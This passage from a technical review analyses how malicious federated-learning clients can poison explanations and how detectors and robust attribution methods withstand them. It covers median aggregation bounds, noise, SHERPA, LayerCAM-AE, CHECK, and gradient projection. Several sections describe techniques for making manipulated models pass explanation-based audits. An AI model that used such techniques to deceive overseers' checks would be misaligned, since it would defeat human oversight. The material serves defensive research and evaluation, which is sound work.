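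$$\big\|\mathrm{Agg}(u) - \mathrm{Agg}(v)\big\|_1 \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|u_i - v_i\|_1$$

The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The coordinatewise median does not satisfy this inequality, although Wasif and colleagues write that it does. Suppose three clients give a feature the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, so the median is 0.5. If the middle client changes its score to 0.6, the median moves by 0.1, but the average change across the clients is only 0.033. The inequality still fails if we add a second feature so that each client's scores sum to 1, because both sides double.

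The plain mean satisfies the assumption, but a trimmed mean generally does not. With eight clients, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth values. A client in one of those positions can therefore move the median by half of its own change, four times what the assumption allows. The argument that disagreement shrinks from round to round depends on this assumption. The paper refers to an appendix section for the full proof, but that section describes network architectures. Disagreement might still shrink in practice, but the theory does not establish it.

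A correct guarantee does exist. An early analysis, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), derived error rates for training with medians and trimmed means, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for the median that is easy to apply here. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the squared distance between the median and the honest clients' average is at most $\kappa$ times the honest clients' own variance, where

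$$\kappa = 4\Big(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2$$

For eight clients, $\kappa$ is 5.4 with one liar, 9 with two and 25 with three. With four, the denominator is zero and there is no guarantee. For a single pixel, three liars who all report a very high score can raise the median at most to the average of the two highest honest scores, while four can raise it without limit. xFedAlign's results also got worse as the number of liars rose, from 2 changed pixels to 27 to 49.

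The bound depends on the honest clients' variance. If they agree exactly, a dishonest minority can't move the median, and if they differ a lot, the guarantee is weak. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reports that when models were trained on an extremely uneven split of MNIST, several robust rules, including the coordinatewise median, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. Those clients were sending gradients, and explanation reports might behave better, but xFedAlign's smaller advantage on uneven data suggests a similar weakness.

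The number of features can matter too. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) gives a version of the bound that uses plain distances instead of squared ones and grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, which is a factor of 28 for 784 pixels. The bound describes a worst case, and an actual attack may fall far short of it.

A median can also discard what an honest minority reports. If only three of eight hospitals report a feature, its median score is zero before noise, even if the feature is vital for their patients. In an extreme case, three clients each put their whole score on a different feature, and the median is zero for every feature, which leaves nothing to rescale. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) ruled out the coordinatewise median for a related system because its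 output may not sum to 1.

### Does the noise help?

Wasif and colleagues argue that noise makes the reports harder to poison, because attackers can bias sharp, exact scores more precisely. Their evidence is that more noise lowered the drift index in an experiment without attackers. They did not repeat the poisoning test at different noise levels.

There is a good argument that adding noise instead makes false reports more damaging. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) studied surveys in which each user adds noise to an answer before sending it. They proved that liars can distort the results of such surveys much more than they could without the noise. Their theorem covers protocols with a single exchange of messages, so it does not strictly apply to 15 rounds of training, but in both cases noise spreads out the honest reports and a liar does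 not have to add any.

The stated settings would make this problem severe. The 128 scores in a report sum to at most 1, so they average less than 0.008, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If clients add noise to every pixel, as the algorithm specifies, and two of the eight clients lie by reporting very high scores for a pixel, they would raise its median by about 0.04 on average, five times the size of a typical honest score. Without noise, the same two clients would not change the median if the six honest clients agreed.

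The reported results are far too stable for noise this large, which would make the priors very different even between two clean runs. The experiments may have scaled the noise differently or measured explanations that the noise barely affected.

### Reports that the server is not supposed to see

According to the paper, clients send their reports by secure aggregation, and the server sees only the combined result. But the server also takes a median, which requires the individual reports.

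A protocol such as the one in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) reveals only the sum of the clients' scores, which does not determine their median. For example, the scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 sum to 1.5 and have a median of 0.4, while three scores of 0.5 have the same sum and a median of 0.5.

An operator who wanted to use xFedAlign would therefore have to choose between privacy and protection against false reports. The server can take the median only if it receives individual reports, but the privacy argument relies on hiding them. If it receives only their sum, it can compute only a mean, as FedAttr-Agg does, which does not protect against false reports. Some newer protocols, such as *VFEFL* (2025), aim to hide individual messages and still resist malicious clients, but xFedAlign does not use one.

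The same conflict is more obvious in FedXChain. Atmoko and colleagues have each client add a random mask to hide its SHAP report, but in their algorithm the client sends the mask along with the masked report, so the server can subtract it. The server needs the individual reports to compute how far each client is from the consensus.

### Is a shared prior worth having?

The argument for a shared prior is strongest when only a few clients lie and they don't coordinate. A false explanation report also gives a client less influence than a false model update, which it can scale to any size under plain averaging. If the server checks that each report has no negative scores and sums to 1, one liar among eight can shift even a plain mean by at most an eighth of the largest possible distance between two valid reports.

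Roux and colleagues tested this idea in a system where clients send predictions instead of weights. Each client reports its predicted class probabilities for a shared set of unlabelled images, and the server trains its model on the average. Accuracy fell only slightly when nearly half of the clients sent random false labels, whereas a FedAvg model was ruined when 10% of clients sent random noise in place of weights.

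Carefully chosen false reports did much more harm. When 9 of 20 clients sent them and the server took the mean of all reports, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.7% to 68.4%. Using the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, raised accuracy to 78.4%. A defence that also uses each client's past behaviour reached 85.5%. Robust aggregation therefore helps when clients send false reports that others learn from, although these figures are for predictions, not attributions.

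A shared prior gives dishonest clients a way to influence honest clients' explanations. When clients explain the model separately, one hospital's false report does not affect what another hospital sees. In xFedAlign, once dishonest clients control the prior, the penalty pulls every honest client's explanation towards it. All the hospitals may then see similar, wrong heatmaps and be reassured by the agreement.

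These explanations would be strictly false, because the main model has not changed, only the surrogate that explains it. The surrogate must still match the model's predictions, which limits how much it can change. But neighbouring pixels in a digit usually have similar values, so a linear surrogate can shift weight from one pixel to another and predict almost as well, like the two models in the duplicated-temperature table.

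A deletion test might not reveal the shift either. When Wasif and colleagues raised the penalty strength from 0 to 0.4, the deletion score fell only from 0.172 to 0.169. They take this as evidence that alignment does not harm faithfulness, which is a fair reading if the prior is honest. It could also mean that the test is insensitive to changes of this kind.

The harm a captured prior would do depends on how strongly the penalty pulls clients toward it. At the default setting, the penalty reduced drift by only 9%, which suggests that it would not pull honest clients very far. But a weak penalty also does little to make explanations consistent, and raising $\beta$ would increase both this benefit and the danger.

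The attackers in the poisoning test were also crude. They pushed the same pixels every time and made no attempt to look honest. The team leaves attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Roux and colleagues tested such attackers in their own system by restricting them to predictions within the range of the honest ones. In practice, each attacker copied whichever honest prediction was most harmful. On CIFAR-100, this cut accuracy under the system's best defence from 62.1% to 46.4%, slightly below what a plain mean achieved against the same attack.

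In Roux's setup, the liars could see every honest report before sending their own. A lying client in xFedAlign sees only its own explanations and the prior, so it would have to guess how widely the honest reports vary. But it receives a new prior every round and can use it to check how well its last lie worked.

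## Telling manipulation from ordinary disagreement

Honest clients' explanations differ even when nobody is attacking, because the clients have different data. Wasif and colleagues measured this with eight clients on each of eight datasets. Each client explained the model separately, and the team calculated the Explanation Drift Index, on which 0 means full agreement:

| Dataset | Drift, even split | Drift, uneven split |
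| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Brain scans | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| AG News (articles) | 0.302 | 0.263 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| German credit | 0.011 | 0.072 |
| Card fraud | 0.007 | 0.001 |

On MNIST, moving from even to uneven data raised the drift by 0.090. In the poisoning test, making 40% of the clients malicious raised it by about 0.011, roughly an eighth as much. So a drift of 0.10 could come from honest clients with fairly uneven data, or from attackers among clients whose data are slightly more alike. No single threshold would suit every dataset, since drift among honest clients ranged from 0.001 to 0.302. On AG News and card fraud, moving to uneven data lowered the drift.

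### Retraining with another random seed

Retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed also changes its attributions. The seed sets things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each task. They kept copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly and compared explanations only on texts where every copy predicted the same label. For each text, they correlated each copy's attribution with the average of the others.

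In the easiest task, the model had to say whether a ten-word text contained "John" or "James". The correlation was close to 1 because the explanations from all the copies highlighted the name. The team then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Models could still learn this task perfectly, but the correlation for the second class fell to about 0.7 because its texts no longer contained a telltale word. A detector with one threshold for both classes would raise false alarms on the second class or miss attacks on the first.

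Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally gave lower agreement about the top features than changing the data order or the units randomly switched off during training. On images, the differences between these sources were smaller. This helps slightly in federated learning because a server that repeats a training run can reuse the same starting weights, though the random choice of clients and the order of their data would still vary.

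A model's architecture can affect its explanations more than the random seed does. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions each of several image models to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. Heatmaps were mostly stable between versions of the same architecture, but agreement between architectures was generally weak, even when the models predicted about equally well. All ten versions of an architecture shared a frozen, pretrained network and differed only in a small part added at the end, so versions trained from scratch would probably have agreed less.

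Some explanation software adds its own randomness. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared the effect of retraining a model with the effect of rerunning SHAP on the same model. Retraining usually caused more disagreement on the small German Credit and Diabetes datasets, while rerunning SHAP caused more on two larger datasets. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used a different kind of explanation for models of students on four courses and found that retraining had by far the larger effect. A server can remove most of the explainer's randomness by using the same explainer seed and background examples for every model.

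*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) says that two models exhibit *multiplicity* if their performance is within a set tolerance but they differ by more than another tolerance on some other measure, such as their explanations. Two honest models can meet this definition, and so can a clean model and a manipulated one, so disagreement alone is not evidence of an attack. A detector has to show that the models disagree more than honestly trained models do.

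### What a detector needs

To test a suspicious global model, a server needs a *probe set*, a set of inputs on which to compute attributions. The probes should be held out from training and kept secret, since an attacker who knew them could prepare for them. The server also needs several known clean models for comparison, with the same architecture and training recipe, because a single clean model would not show how much attributions normally vary. Riya's experiment on recoloured images lacked this comparison.

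With $n$ clean models and the suspicious one, the server can give each of the $n+1$ models a score for how far its attributions are from the others':

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \ne i}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} D\big(A(w_i, x),\, A(w_j, x)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the probe set, and, as before, $A$ is an attribution and $D$ is the distance between two attributions. If the suspicious model has not been manipulated and differs from the others only by chance, each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score. So if the server raises an alarm only when the suspicious model scores highest, the false-alarm rate is $1/(n+1)$. A rate of 5% requires 19 clean models, and a rate of 1% requires 99.

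For example, suppose the 19 clean models score between 0.31 and 0.42. The test would flag a suspicious model that scores 0.47. A model that scores 0.40 would pass, but it could still be manipulated, because the test cannot detect a manipulation smaller than the normal spread.

It is hard to get clean models that differ from the suspicious one only by chance, because the server does not have the clients' data. If it trains the clean models on public data, an honest global model might score highest because hospital patients differ from the people in the public dataset. If it asks the clients to repeat the training, the malicious ones will take part again.

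False alarms also accumulate. If a server tests each of 20 honest clients every round, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, it will flag one of them per round on average.

The choice of attribution method affects which manipulations the detector can find. SmoothGrad maps of the *FedXCrop* leaf classifier changed little when the team scrambled the classifier's last layers, so a detector based on these maps might miss a manipulation in those layers.

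Comparing large regions instead of single pixels might reduce the normal spread. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that heatmaps vary between training seeds, but finds that most of its correlations between models' region scores are highly stable. However, a small piece of evidence, such as a scanner label, may share its region with a lot of ordinary tissue.

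### A worked example with drift

The MNIST figures are detailed enough to estimate how well a simple detector would work. Over five runs without attackers, the drift was 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.001 on even data, and 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.006 on uneven data. Assume that this variation follows a normal distribution and that an attack adds the same amount of drift to both splits. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, which is 0.0216 for even data and 0.120 for uneven data. The chance of detecting an attack is then:

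| Malicious clients | Drift added | Detected, even data | Detected, uneven data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 29% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.0041 | 99% | 17% |
| 30% | 0.0075 | over 99% | 35% |
| 40% | 0.0115 | over 99% | 61% |

On uneven data, an attack by 10% of the clients would set off the alarm hardly more often than no attack at all.

Even these estimates are optimistic, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A prediction interval based on the t-distribution, the usual correction for small samples, raises the uneven-data threshold to 0.124. That is above the 0.1215 expected when 40% of clients are malicious, so the detector would miss even that attack more than half the time.

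The server would also have to know how uneven its clients' data are. If it applied the threshold for even data to honest clients with uneven data, it would raise a false alarm almost every time.

### Screening clients by their attributions

Existing systems avoid the need for clean models by comparing the clients with one another. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, in *SHERPA*, describe a server that does the following in each round:

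1. It takes each client's model and computes SHAP scores for every class on a few probe inputs.
2. It groups the results with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points and marks the rest as outliers.
3. It looks for groups that mix classes. Honest clients' attributions for the digit 3 should end up together, and apart from those for 7.
4. It gives a suspicion point for each attribution in a mixed group. It then removes clients with more points than average and gives less weight to any others that have points.

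In the tests, the attackers trained on wrong labels. These are the results for 20 clients, half of which had randomly changed their labels:

| Dataset | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 90% | 0% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 92% | 6% |
| NSL-KDD (network traffic) | 98% | 24% |
| 5G-NIDD (network traffic) | 86% | 16% |

In a separate MNIST test, SHERPA classified 98% of clients correctly when 80% of them were malicious, a proportion at which a median would fail. SHERPA still works because random labels scramble the attributions for all ten digits, so the attackers' results form one mixed group while the honest minority's groups stay pure.

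The false alarms matter more when attackers are rare. If only one of 20 clients were malicious and the NSL-KDD rates stayed the same, the server would on average flag four to five honest clients along with the attacker. More than 80% of the clients it flagged would be honest.

Detection is much more accurate with more probe images. When the task was to classify faces as male or female, one probe image caught 60% of attackers and flagged 46% of honest clients, while five images caught all the attackers and flagged 9% of honest clients. On MNIST, the false alarm rate with a single image was 0% in one experiment and 15% in another, and with two images it was 1.4%. The probes also have to cover every class. One poisoned model, trained to call every digit a 3, had nearly normal attributions when the probe was a 3 and scattered attributions when it was a 6.

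SHERPA's scoring rule uses the average number of points as its threshold, so unless all clients have the same number, at least one is always above it. A federation with no attackers could therefore keep losing honest members, most likely those with unusual data, because the clustering would mark their attributions as outliers.

The rule also cannot identify the manipulators in a group that includes honest clients. In one demonstration, three of ten clients swapped the labels 1 and 7. Their attributions for 1 were grouped with the honest clients' attributions for 7, and vice versa. Under the published algorithm, every client would then get the same number of points, although a person looking at the groups could see which three were in the minority. Sandeepa and colleagues report no tests on non-IID data, where honest clients would disagree more.

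*Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests its defense, LayerCAM-AE, on uneven data. LayerCAM-AE runs every client's model on the same test image and produces a heatmap with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a grid separately. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the heatmaps and then rebuilds them. The autoencoder rebuilds common patterns well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a malicious client.

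With 21 honest clients and three attackers, LayerCAM-AE identified every client correctly on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100, for two networks and both even and uneven data. In one very uneven split, the error was 0.214 for each attacker and about 0.007 for each honest client. Multi-Krum, which looks for updates far from the others, caught at most 10% of the attackers in these tests because the attackers kept their updates close to the honest ones.

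Zheng's team flags a client if its error exceeds

$$\delta = \bar R + \beta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of all clients' errors, and $\beta$ is a number the operator chooses. Because the attackers' own errors are included, they raise the threshold. Suppose a fraction $p$ of clients are attackers with the same large error, and the rest share the same small one. The attackers then exceed the threshold only if

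$$\beta < \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For three attackers in 24, the limit is 2.65. This fits the team's results, in which a $\beta$ of 1, 1.5 or 2 gave perfect detection, while 2.5 missed 17% of attackers. (A $\beta$ of 0.5 flagged 32% of honest clients.) For 12 attackers in 24, the limit is 1, so the recommended range of 1 to 2 would no longer be safe. When the team tested 12 attackers, the global model's accuracy was at most 8.1 points lower than with three. But they say that the method assumes attackers are a minority.

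The threshold can also flag honest clients when there are no attackers. If honest clients' errors are roughly normally distributed, a $\beta$ of 1.5 flags about 7% of them, or between one and two clients out of 24 in each round. To reduce such mistakes, the server holds a vote every third round and removes only clients flagged at least twice in the last three rounds. Voting works well against random errors but helps much less for a hospital with unusual patients, because it may look unusual in every round.

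This problem appeared on the uneven split of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Zheng and colleagues explain that some honest clients had no examples of the test image's class, so their heatmaps looked abnormal. However, the reported false-alarm rate of 23.8% is inconsistent with the claim that 98.8% of clients were classified correctly, because that many false alarms would put accuracy below 80%.

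The heatmap method can also cause false alarms. When the team used Grad-CAM instead of LayerCAM, four honest clients' models produced no heatmap in one round, and the system wrongly flagged those clients as attackers.

Neither team tested attackers who change attributions while preserving accuracy. SHERPA's attackers reduced accuracy on MNIST from 87.5% to 76.9%, and Zheng's also tried to make the model worse. A model that misclassifies the probe image is likely to have a strange heatmap for it. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) relies on poor performance even more directly. Its server generates synthetic data and looks for models with unusually high loss on that data, which an accuracy-preserving attacker's model may not have.

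SHERPA and LayerCAM-AE also assume that an explanation accurately describes the submitted model. The server computes the explanations itself, so a client cannot substitute one from a different model. But the explanation can still misrepresent the submitted model, as Heo showed with manipulated networks. Research has also shown that explanations can be made to look normal on selected inputs. Normal-looking attributions on a probe set are therefore only weak evidence that a client is honest.

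### Matching an explanation to its model

The assumption is even weaker when clients compute the explanations and send them with their models. A client could send a poisoned model with a harmless explanation taken from another model. CHECK, a method published in December 2025, tests for this mismatch by trying to reconstruct the input used to compute the explanation.

The server guesses the input, explains the submitted model's prediction for it, and adjusts the guess to bring that explanation closer to the client's. If the client's explanation came from the submitted model, this search should be able to find an input that reproduces it. If not, using that model should send the search in the wrong direction and result in a poor match.

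For the duplicated-temperature table, suppose a client submits the model $-4x_1 + 5x_2$ with the explanation $(1, 0)$. This model's gradient is $(-4, 5)$ for every input, so no input can produce $(1, 0)$, and the server can detect that the explanation does not match the model.

False explanations are harder to detect with other models. The gradient of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, so *any* explanation fits some input. If the true explanation is $(6, 6)$, from the record $(3, 3)$, a false explanation of $(6, 0)$ fits the input $(3, 0)$ just as well. The server could reject it only if it knew that a patient's two temperature entries are always equal.

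The experiments used SHAP and plain gradients with three types of network, on three tables of personal data (Adult Census, Bank Marketing and Health Heritage) and two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10). On all five datasets, CHECK's scores for honest and malicious clients differed significantly, with $p$ far below 0.05 in a Mann–Whitney test of whether one group's scores tend to rank above the other's.

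That is evidence of a real difference, but not a detection rate. With 1,000 scores in each group, $p$ would be about 0.0001 even if a malicious client looked worse than an honest one only 55% of the time. The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, and the full results will not be public until November 2028.

Experiments over several rounds showed that early verification is critical. One likely reason is that honest clients start each round from the global model, so once the server has averaged a poisoned model into it, their models may come to resemble the attacker's. But attributions also tend to change quickly early in training, so the server would need to know how honest clients score in the same round, not at the end of training.

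### The cost to privacy

CHECK works by attacking the clients' privacy. The better the reconstruction, the more confident the server can be that the explanation is genuine, and the more it may learn about the record behind it. In the example with squares, a successful check recovers the patient's exact data. Most of this privacy loss falls on honest clients, because the server should be able to reconstruct their records.

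CHECK is needed only when the input is private, and successfully reconstructing a private input does harm. If clients explained a public or synthetic input instead of a patient's record, the server could itself run the explanation software on the submitted model and compare the results, without reconstructing anything.

A client that adds noise to its model to protect its data might fit its own explanation less well, and CHECK might then flag it as suspicious. *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes* (2025) describes one such defence, DRArmor, which clients use to find layers that a malicious server has planted in the model to extract their data. In tests with 200 clients, it detected these layers with 87% accuracy. It then adds noise to the suspicious layers, which reduced data leakage by 62.5% compared with existing defences. The attacks it defends against reconstruct data from model updates, not explanations.

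Clients could instead average their explanations over many records before sending them, as they do in xFedAlign. This would hide individual patients better, but CHECK would no longer have a single input to reconstruct. Some privacy risk would also remain. Wasif and colleagues warn that the top features in such reports can reveal what is common or rare among a client's patients, and that someone who follows the combined report over many rounds could link changes in it to outside events.

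## How well attribution methods withstand manipulation

A federation could choose an attribution method that is hard to manipulate instead of trying to detect manipulated attributions. Researchers have proposed many such methods, but most of this work assumes an attacker who alters the input, whereas a malicious client mostly alters the model.

### Changed inputs and changed weights

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that their heatmaps looked like those of other photographs. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. This worked for all six attribution methods they tried, without changing the model or any picture's predicted class.

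The usual requirement for robustness to such attacks is that a small change to the input $x$ makes only a small change to the attribution $\phi$:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that plain gradients fail this test in practice. But passing it would not show whether a method withstands changed weights. In the duplicated-temperature table, the gradients of $f$ and $g$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(-4, 5)$ at every input, so both models pass with $L = 0$, the best possible value. Yet replacing $f$ with $g$ reverses the ranking of the features without changing any prediction on real data.

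A poisoned update changes the model's weights but leaves the inputs being explained unaltered. So an attribution method's robustness to altered inputs matters in a federation mainly when a participant controls part of the input at prediction time, as in vertical federated learning.

In a related experiment, Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to classify deliberately altered images correctly, and continued this training while they manipulated its weights. The model remained accurate on both normal and altered images, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps still moved to the frame around the picture. The experiment shows that a model's explanations can be easy to manipulate even when its predictions are robust to altered images. It does not test an attribution defence, because this kind of training protects predictions rather than attributions.

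If poisoning changes what a model relies on, a faithful attribution has to change too. A method that produced the same heatmap for every model would be impossible to manipulate but useless. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about inputs in *Rethinking Robustness*. They argue that the usual robustness measures largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so a weakness of the network can be mistaken for a weakness of the attribution method.

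### Methods based on gradients

A plain gradient is easy to manipulate because it depends on the slope at one point, which can change a lot while the model's output hardly changes. Adding the ripple $\delta \sin(x/\delta^2)$ to a model's output changes the output by at most $\delta$ but the slope by up to $1/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the slope changes by up to 100.

Grad-CAM also uses gradients, though it averages them over a coarse grid. Heo's passive manipulations fooled it on most images. However, manipulations aimed at Grad-CAM often had little effect on other methods. In six of nine cases, they fooled LRP on fewer than 6% of images. Manipulations aimed at LRP transferred more strongly to Grad-CAM, fooling it on 31% to 67% of images in eight of nine cases.

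Comparing two methods might expose an attacker who targeted only one, but an attacker can target several at once. Anders and colleagues used a single model to fool the plain gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients. A 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, argues that any claim of stability should name the attribution method, since a result for one method does not carry over to others.

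Heo's team could make VGG19 produce a convincingly false SmoothGrad map only by lowering its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses) by about 10 points. Their other manipulations lowered it by about 1 point. An operator would probably notice a 10-point drop. But this was one network and one manipulation, and the team judged the heatmaps by eye. They also seem to have aimed the training penalty at the plain gradient, so an attack aimed directly at SmoothGrad might reduce accuracy less.

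There is a mathematical reason to expect some protection. Averaging gradients over random noise gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model's output. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ on every input, including the noisy ones. With enough samples, their SmoothGrad attributions then differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\delta}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

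For the ripple above and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 0.08 instead of 100. But the bound does not help if the models differ substantially on the noisy inputs. The two temperature models differ there because the noise makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ unequal, and their SmoothGrad attributions are still $(1, 0)$ and $(-4, 5)$. SmoothGrad therefore removes narrow ripples well, but not a broad tilt away from the data.

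Integrated gradients also averages over many points, but they all lie on one line, so an attacker only has to change the model's slope around that line. For example, adding $\delta \sin((x_1 - x_2)/\delta^2)$ to the model's output leaves it unchanged on the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 3)$, but raises the gradient for $x_1$ by $1/\delta$ at every point on the path. Averaging along the path therefore does not reduce the increase.

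### Methods that query altered inputs

LIME and SHAP use the model's outputs instead of its slopes, so small ripples barely affect them. Their weakness is that they query the model on inputs unlike any real record, which is what Slack's attack exploits. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a bound that explains why this matters. For Shapley values with $d$ features, and two models $f$ and $\tilde f$,

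$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(\tilde f,x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\max_z |f(z) - \tilde f(z)|$$

How the software fills in missing features determines which inputs $z$ the maximum covers. If it uses a fixed baseline, or draws values from the data without regard to the features it has kept, the maximum covers all inputs, realistic or not. If it draws values that fit the kept features (*conditional* filling), the maximum covers only realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all real data have the same attributions.

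For the record $(3, 3)$ in the temperature table, with temperatures scaled to average 0, filling missing values with 0 gives Shapley values of $(3, 0)$ for $f$ and $(-12, 15)$ for $g$. With conditional filling, if one reading is known to be 3, the other must be 3 too. Both models then output 3 if either reading is known and 0 on average if neither is, so both have Shapley values of $(1.5, 1.5)$.

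Lin and colleagues also built logistic regression models that were close to each other on synthetic data, and confirmed that conditional filling made attributions more robust to a change of model. They cite Frye and colleagues' finding that conditional filling can reveal sensitive features that a model hides from ordinary SHAP. Lin and colleagues' results for LIME are less complete because LIME's behaviour depends on several settings.

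Conditional filling gives $x_2$ half the credit in a model that never uses $x_2$. It also requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is error-prone, and its guarantee for changed inputs is weaker. The bound is loose. For 784 pixels, $2\sqrt{d}$ is 56, so if two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, the bound still allows their attributions to differ by 0.56. The bound also holds only if the outputs are close on every realistic input, a much stronger condition than equal accuracy.

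In a federation, a client could estimate the dependence between features from its own records and use that estimate to explain predictions for its own patients, though a small clinic's estimate would be poor. The server would need suitable public data to make such an estimate.

### Smoother activations

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero. These corners let the gradient jump when the input barely moves. Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with a rounded version, softplus, when computing the explanation:

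$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder corner, and the sharpest bend, at zero, has a second derivative of $\beta/4$. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at input $p$, rescaled to length 1. If $p$ and $p_0$ are nearby inputs with the same output, and the gradient does not vanish between them, then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

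Here $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of constant output, which can be much longer than the straight-line distance. Halving $\beta$ halves the bound.

A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well in the experiments. It largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heatmaps had much less effect. The results were similar to SmoothGrad's but needed only one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. The original network still makes the predictions, so they do not change, but the heatmap describes a slightly different network.

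The constant $C$ depends on the weights, which a malicious client changes. The temperature models have no curvature, so smoothing does not help them. Since softplus behaves much like SmoothGrad, it might also remove ripples that an attacker trains into the weights, but the experiments covered only altered inputs. Softplus would be easy to use in a federation because anyone with the global model can swap the activations without seeing more data.

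### Projecting gradients onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose a defence made for changed weights. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary:

$$\hat h(x) = P\,\nabla g(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^{\top}$$

The $q_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions near $x$. In the temperature table there is only one, $q = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, so

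$$P = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}-4\\5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both models now get the same attribution, as does every other model of the form $f + \lambda(x_2 - x_1)$. After the projection, gender's share of the total weight, which the bank had reduced to 0.06%, is also 88% for both the original and the disguised model.

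The projected attribution cannot show which of the two temperature columns a model uses. If the readings later began to differ, $f$ and $g$ would give different predictions, and no one could have foreseen this from the attributions.

With real data, one has to estimate the directions. For the digits and clothing pictures, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the nearest neighbours were too different, so they trained autoencoders instead, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. The projected heatmaps of original and manipulated models looked similar. Even when they trained models specifically to manipulate the projected heatmaps, these heatmaps changed much less than ordinary ones.

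Small errors in the directions can matter a lot if the attacker has made the off-data gradient very large. If an auditor of the bank estimated taxes as 0.41 times income instead of 0.4, the disguised model's projected weights would be 0.9 for gender, $-8.5$ for income and $-3.5$ for taxes. Gender's share would drop from 88% to 7%.

This is a serious problem in a federation, where nobody sees all the data needed to estimate the directions. There are several imperfect ways around it:

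- Each client could use its own records. But a branch of the bank with only female applicants would find no variation in gender, and the projection would set gender's score to zero.
- The server could use public data, if the relationships between features were the same there as in the clients' data.
- For data on a flat surface, each client could send the sum of $xx^{\top}$ over its records. The total is enough to find the directions (if the data are centred), and it would work with secure aggregation. But an attacker could invent records in which income and taxes vary independently. The server would then count that as a real direction, and the projection would let the manipulation through.

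Images are harder because the directions differ from one image to the next, and an image's nearest neighbours may belong to another client. The clients could train a shared autoencoder with FedAvg, but the same attacker could poison the autoencoder too.

### Penalties during training

Another approach is to train the model so that its attributions are stable. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, compared several such methods on altered inputs. The top-k overlap between integrated gradients before and after an attack was 0.47 for an ordinary network and 0.84 for one trained with a penalty on changes in the attribution's direction.

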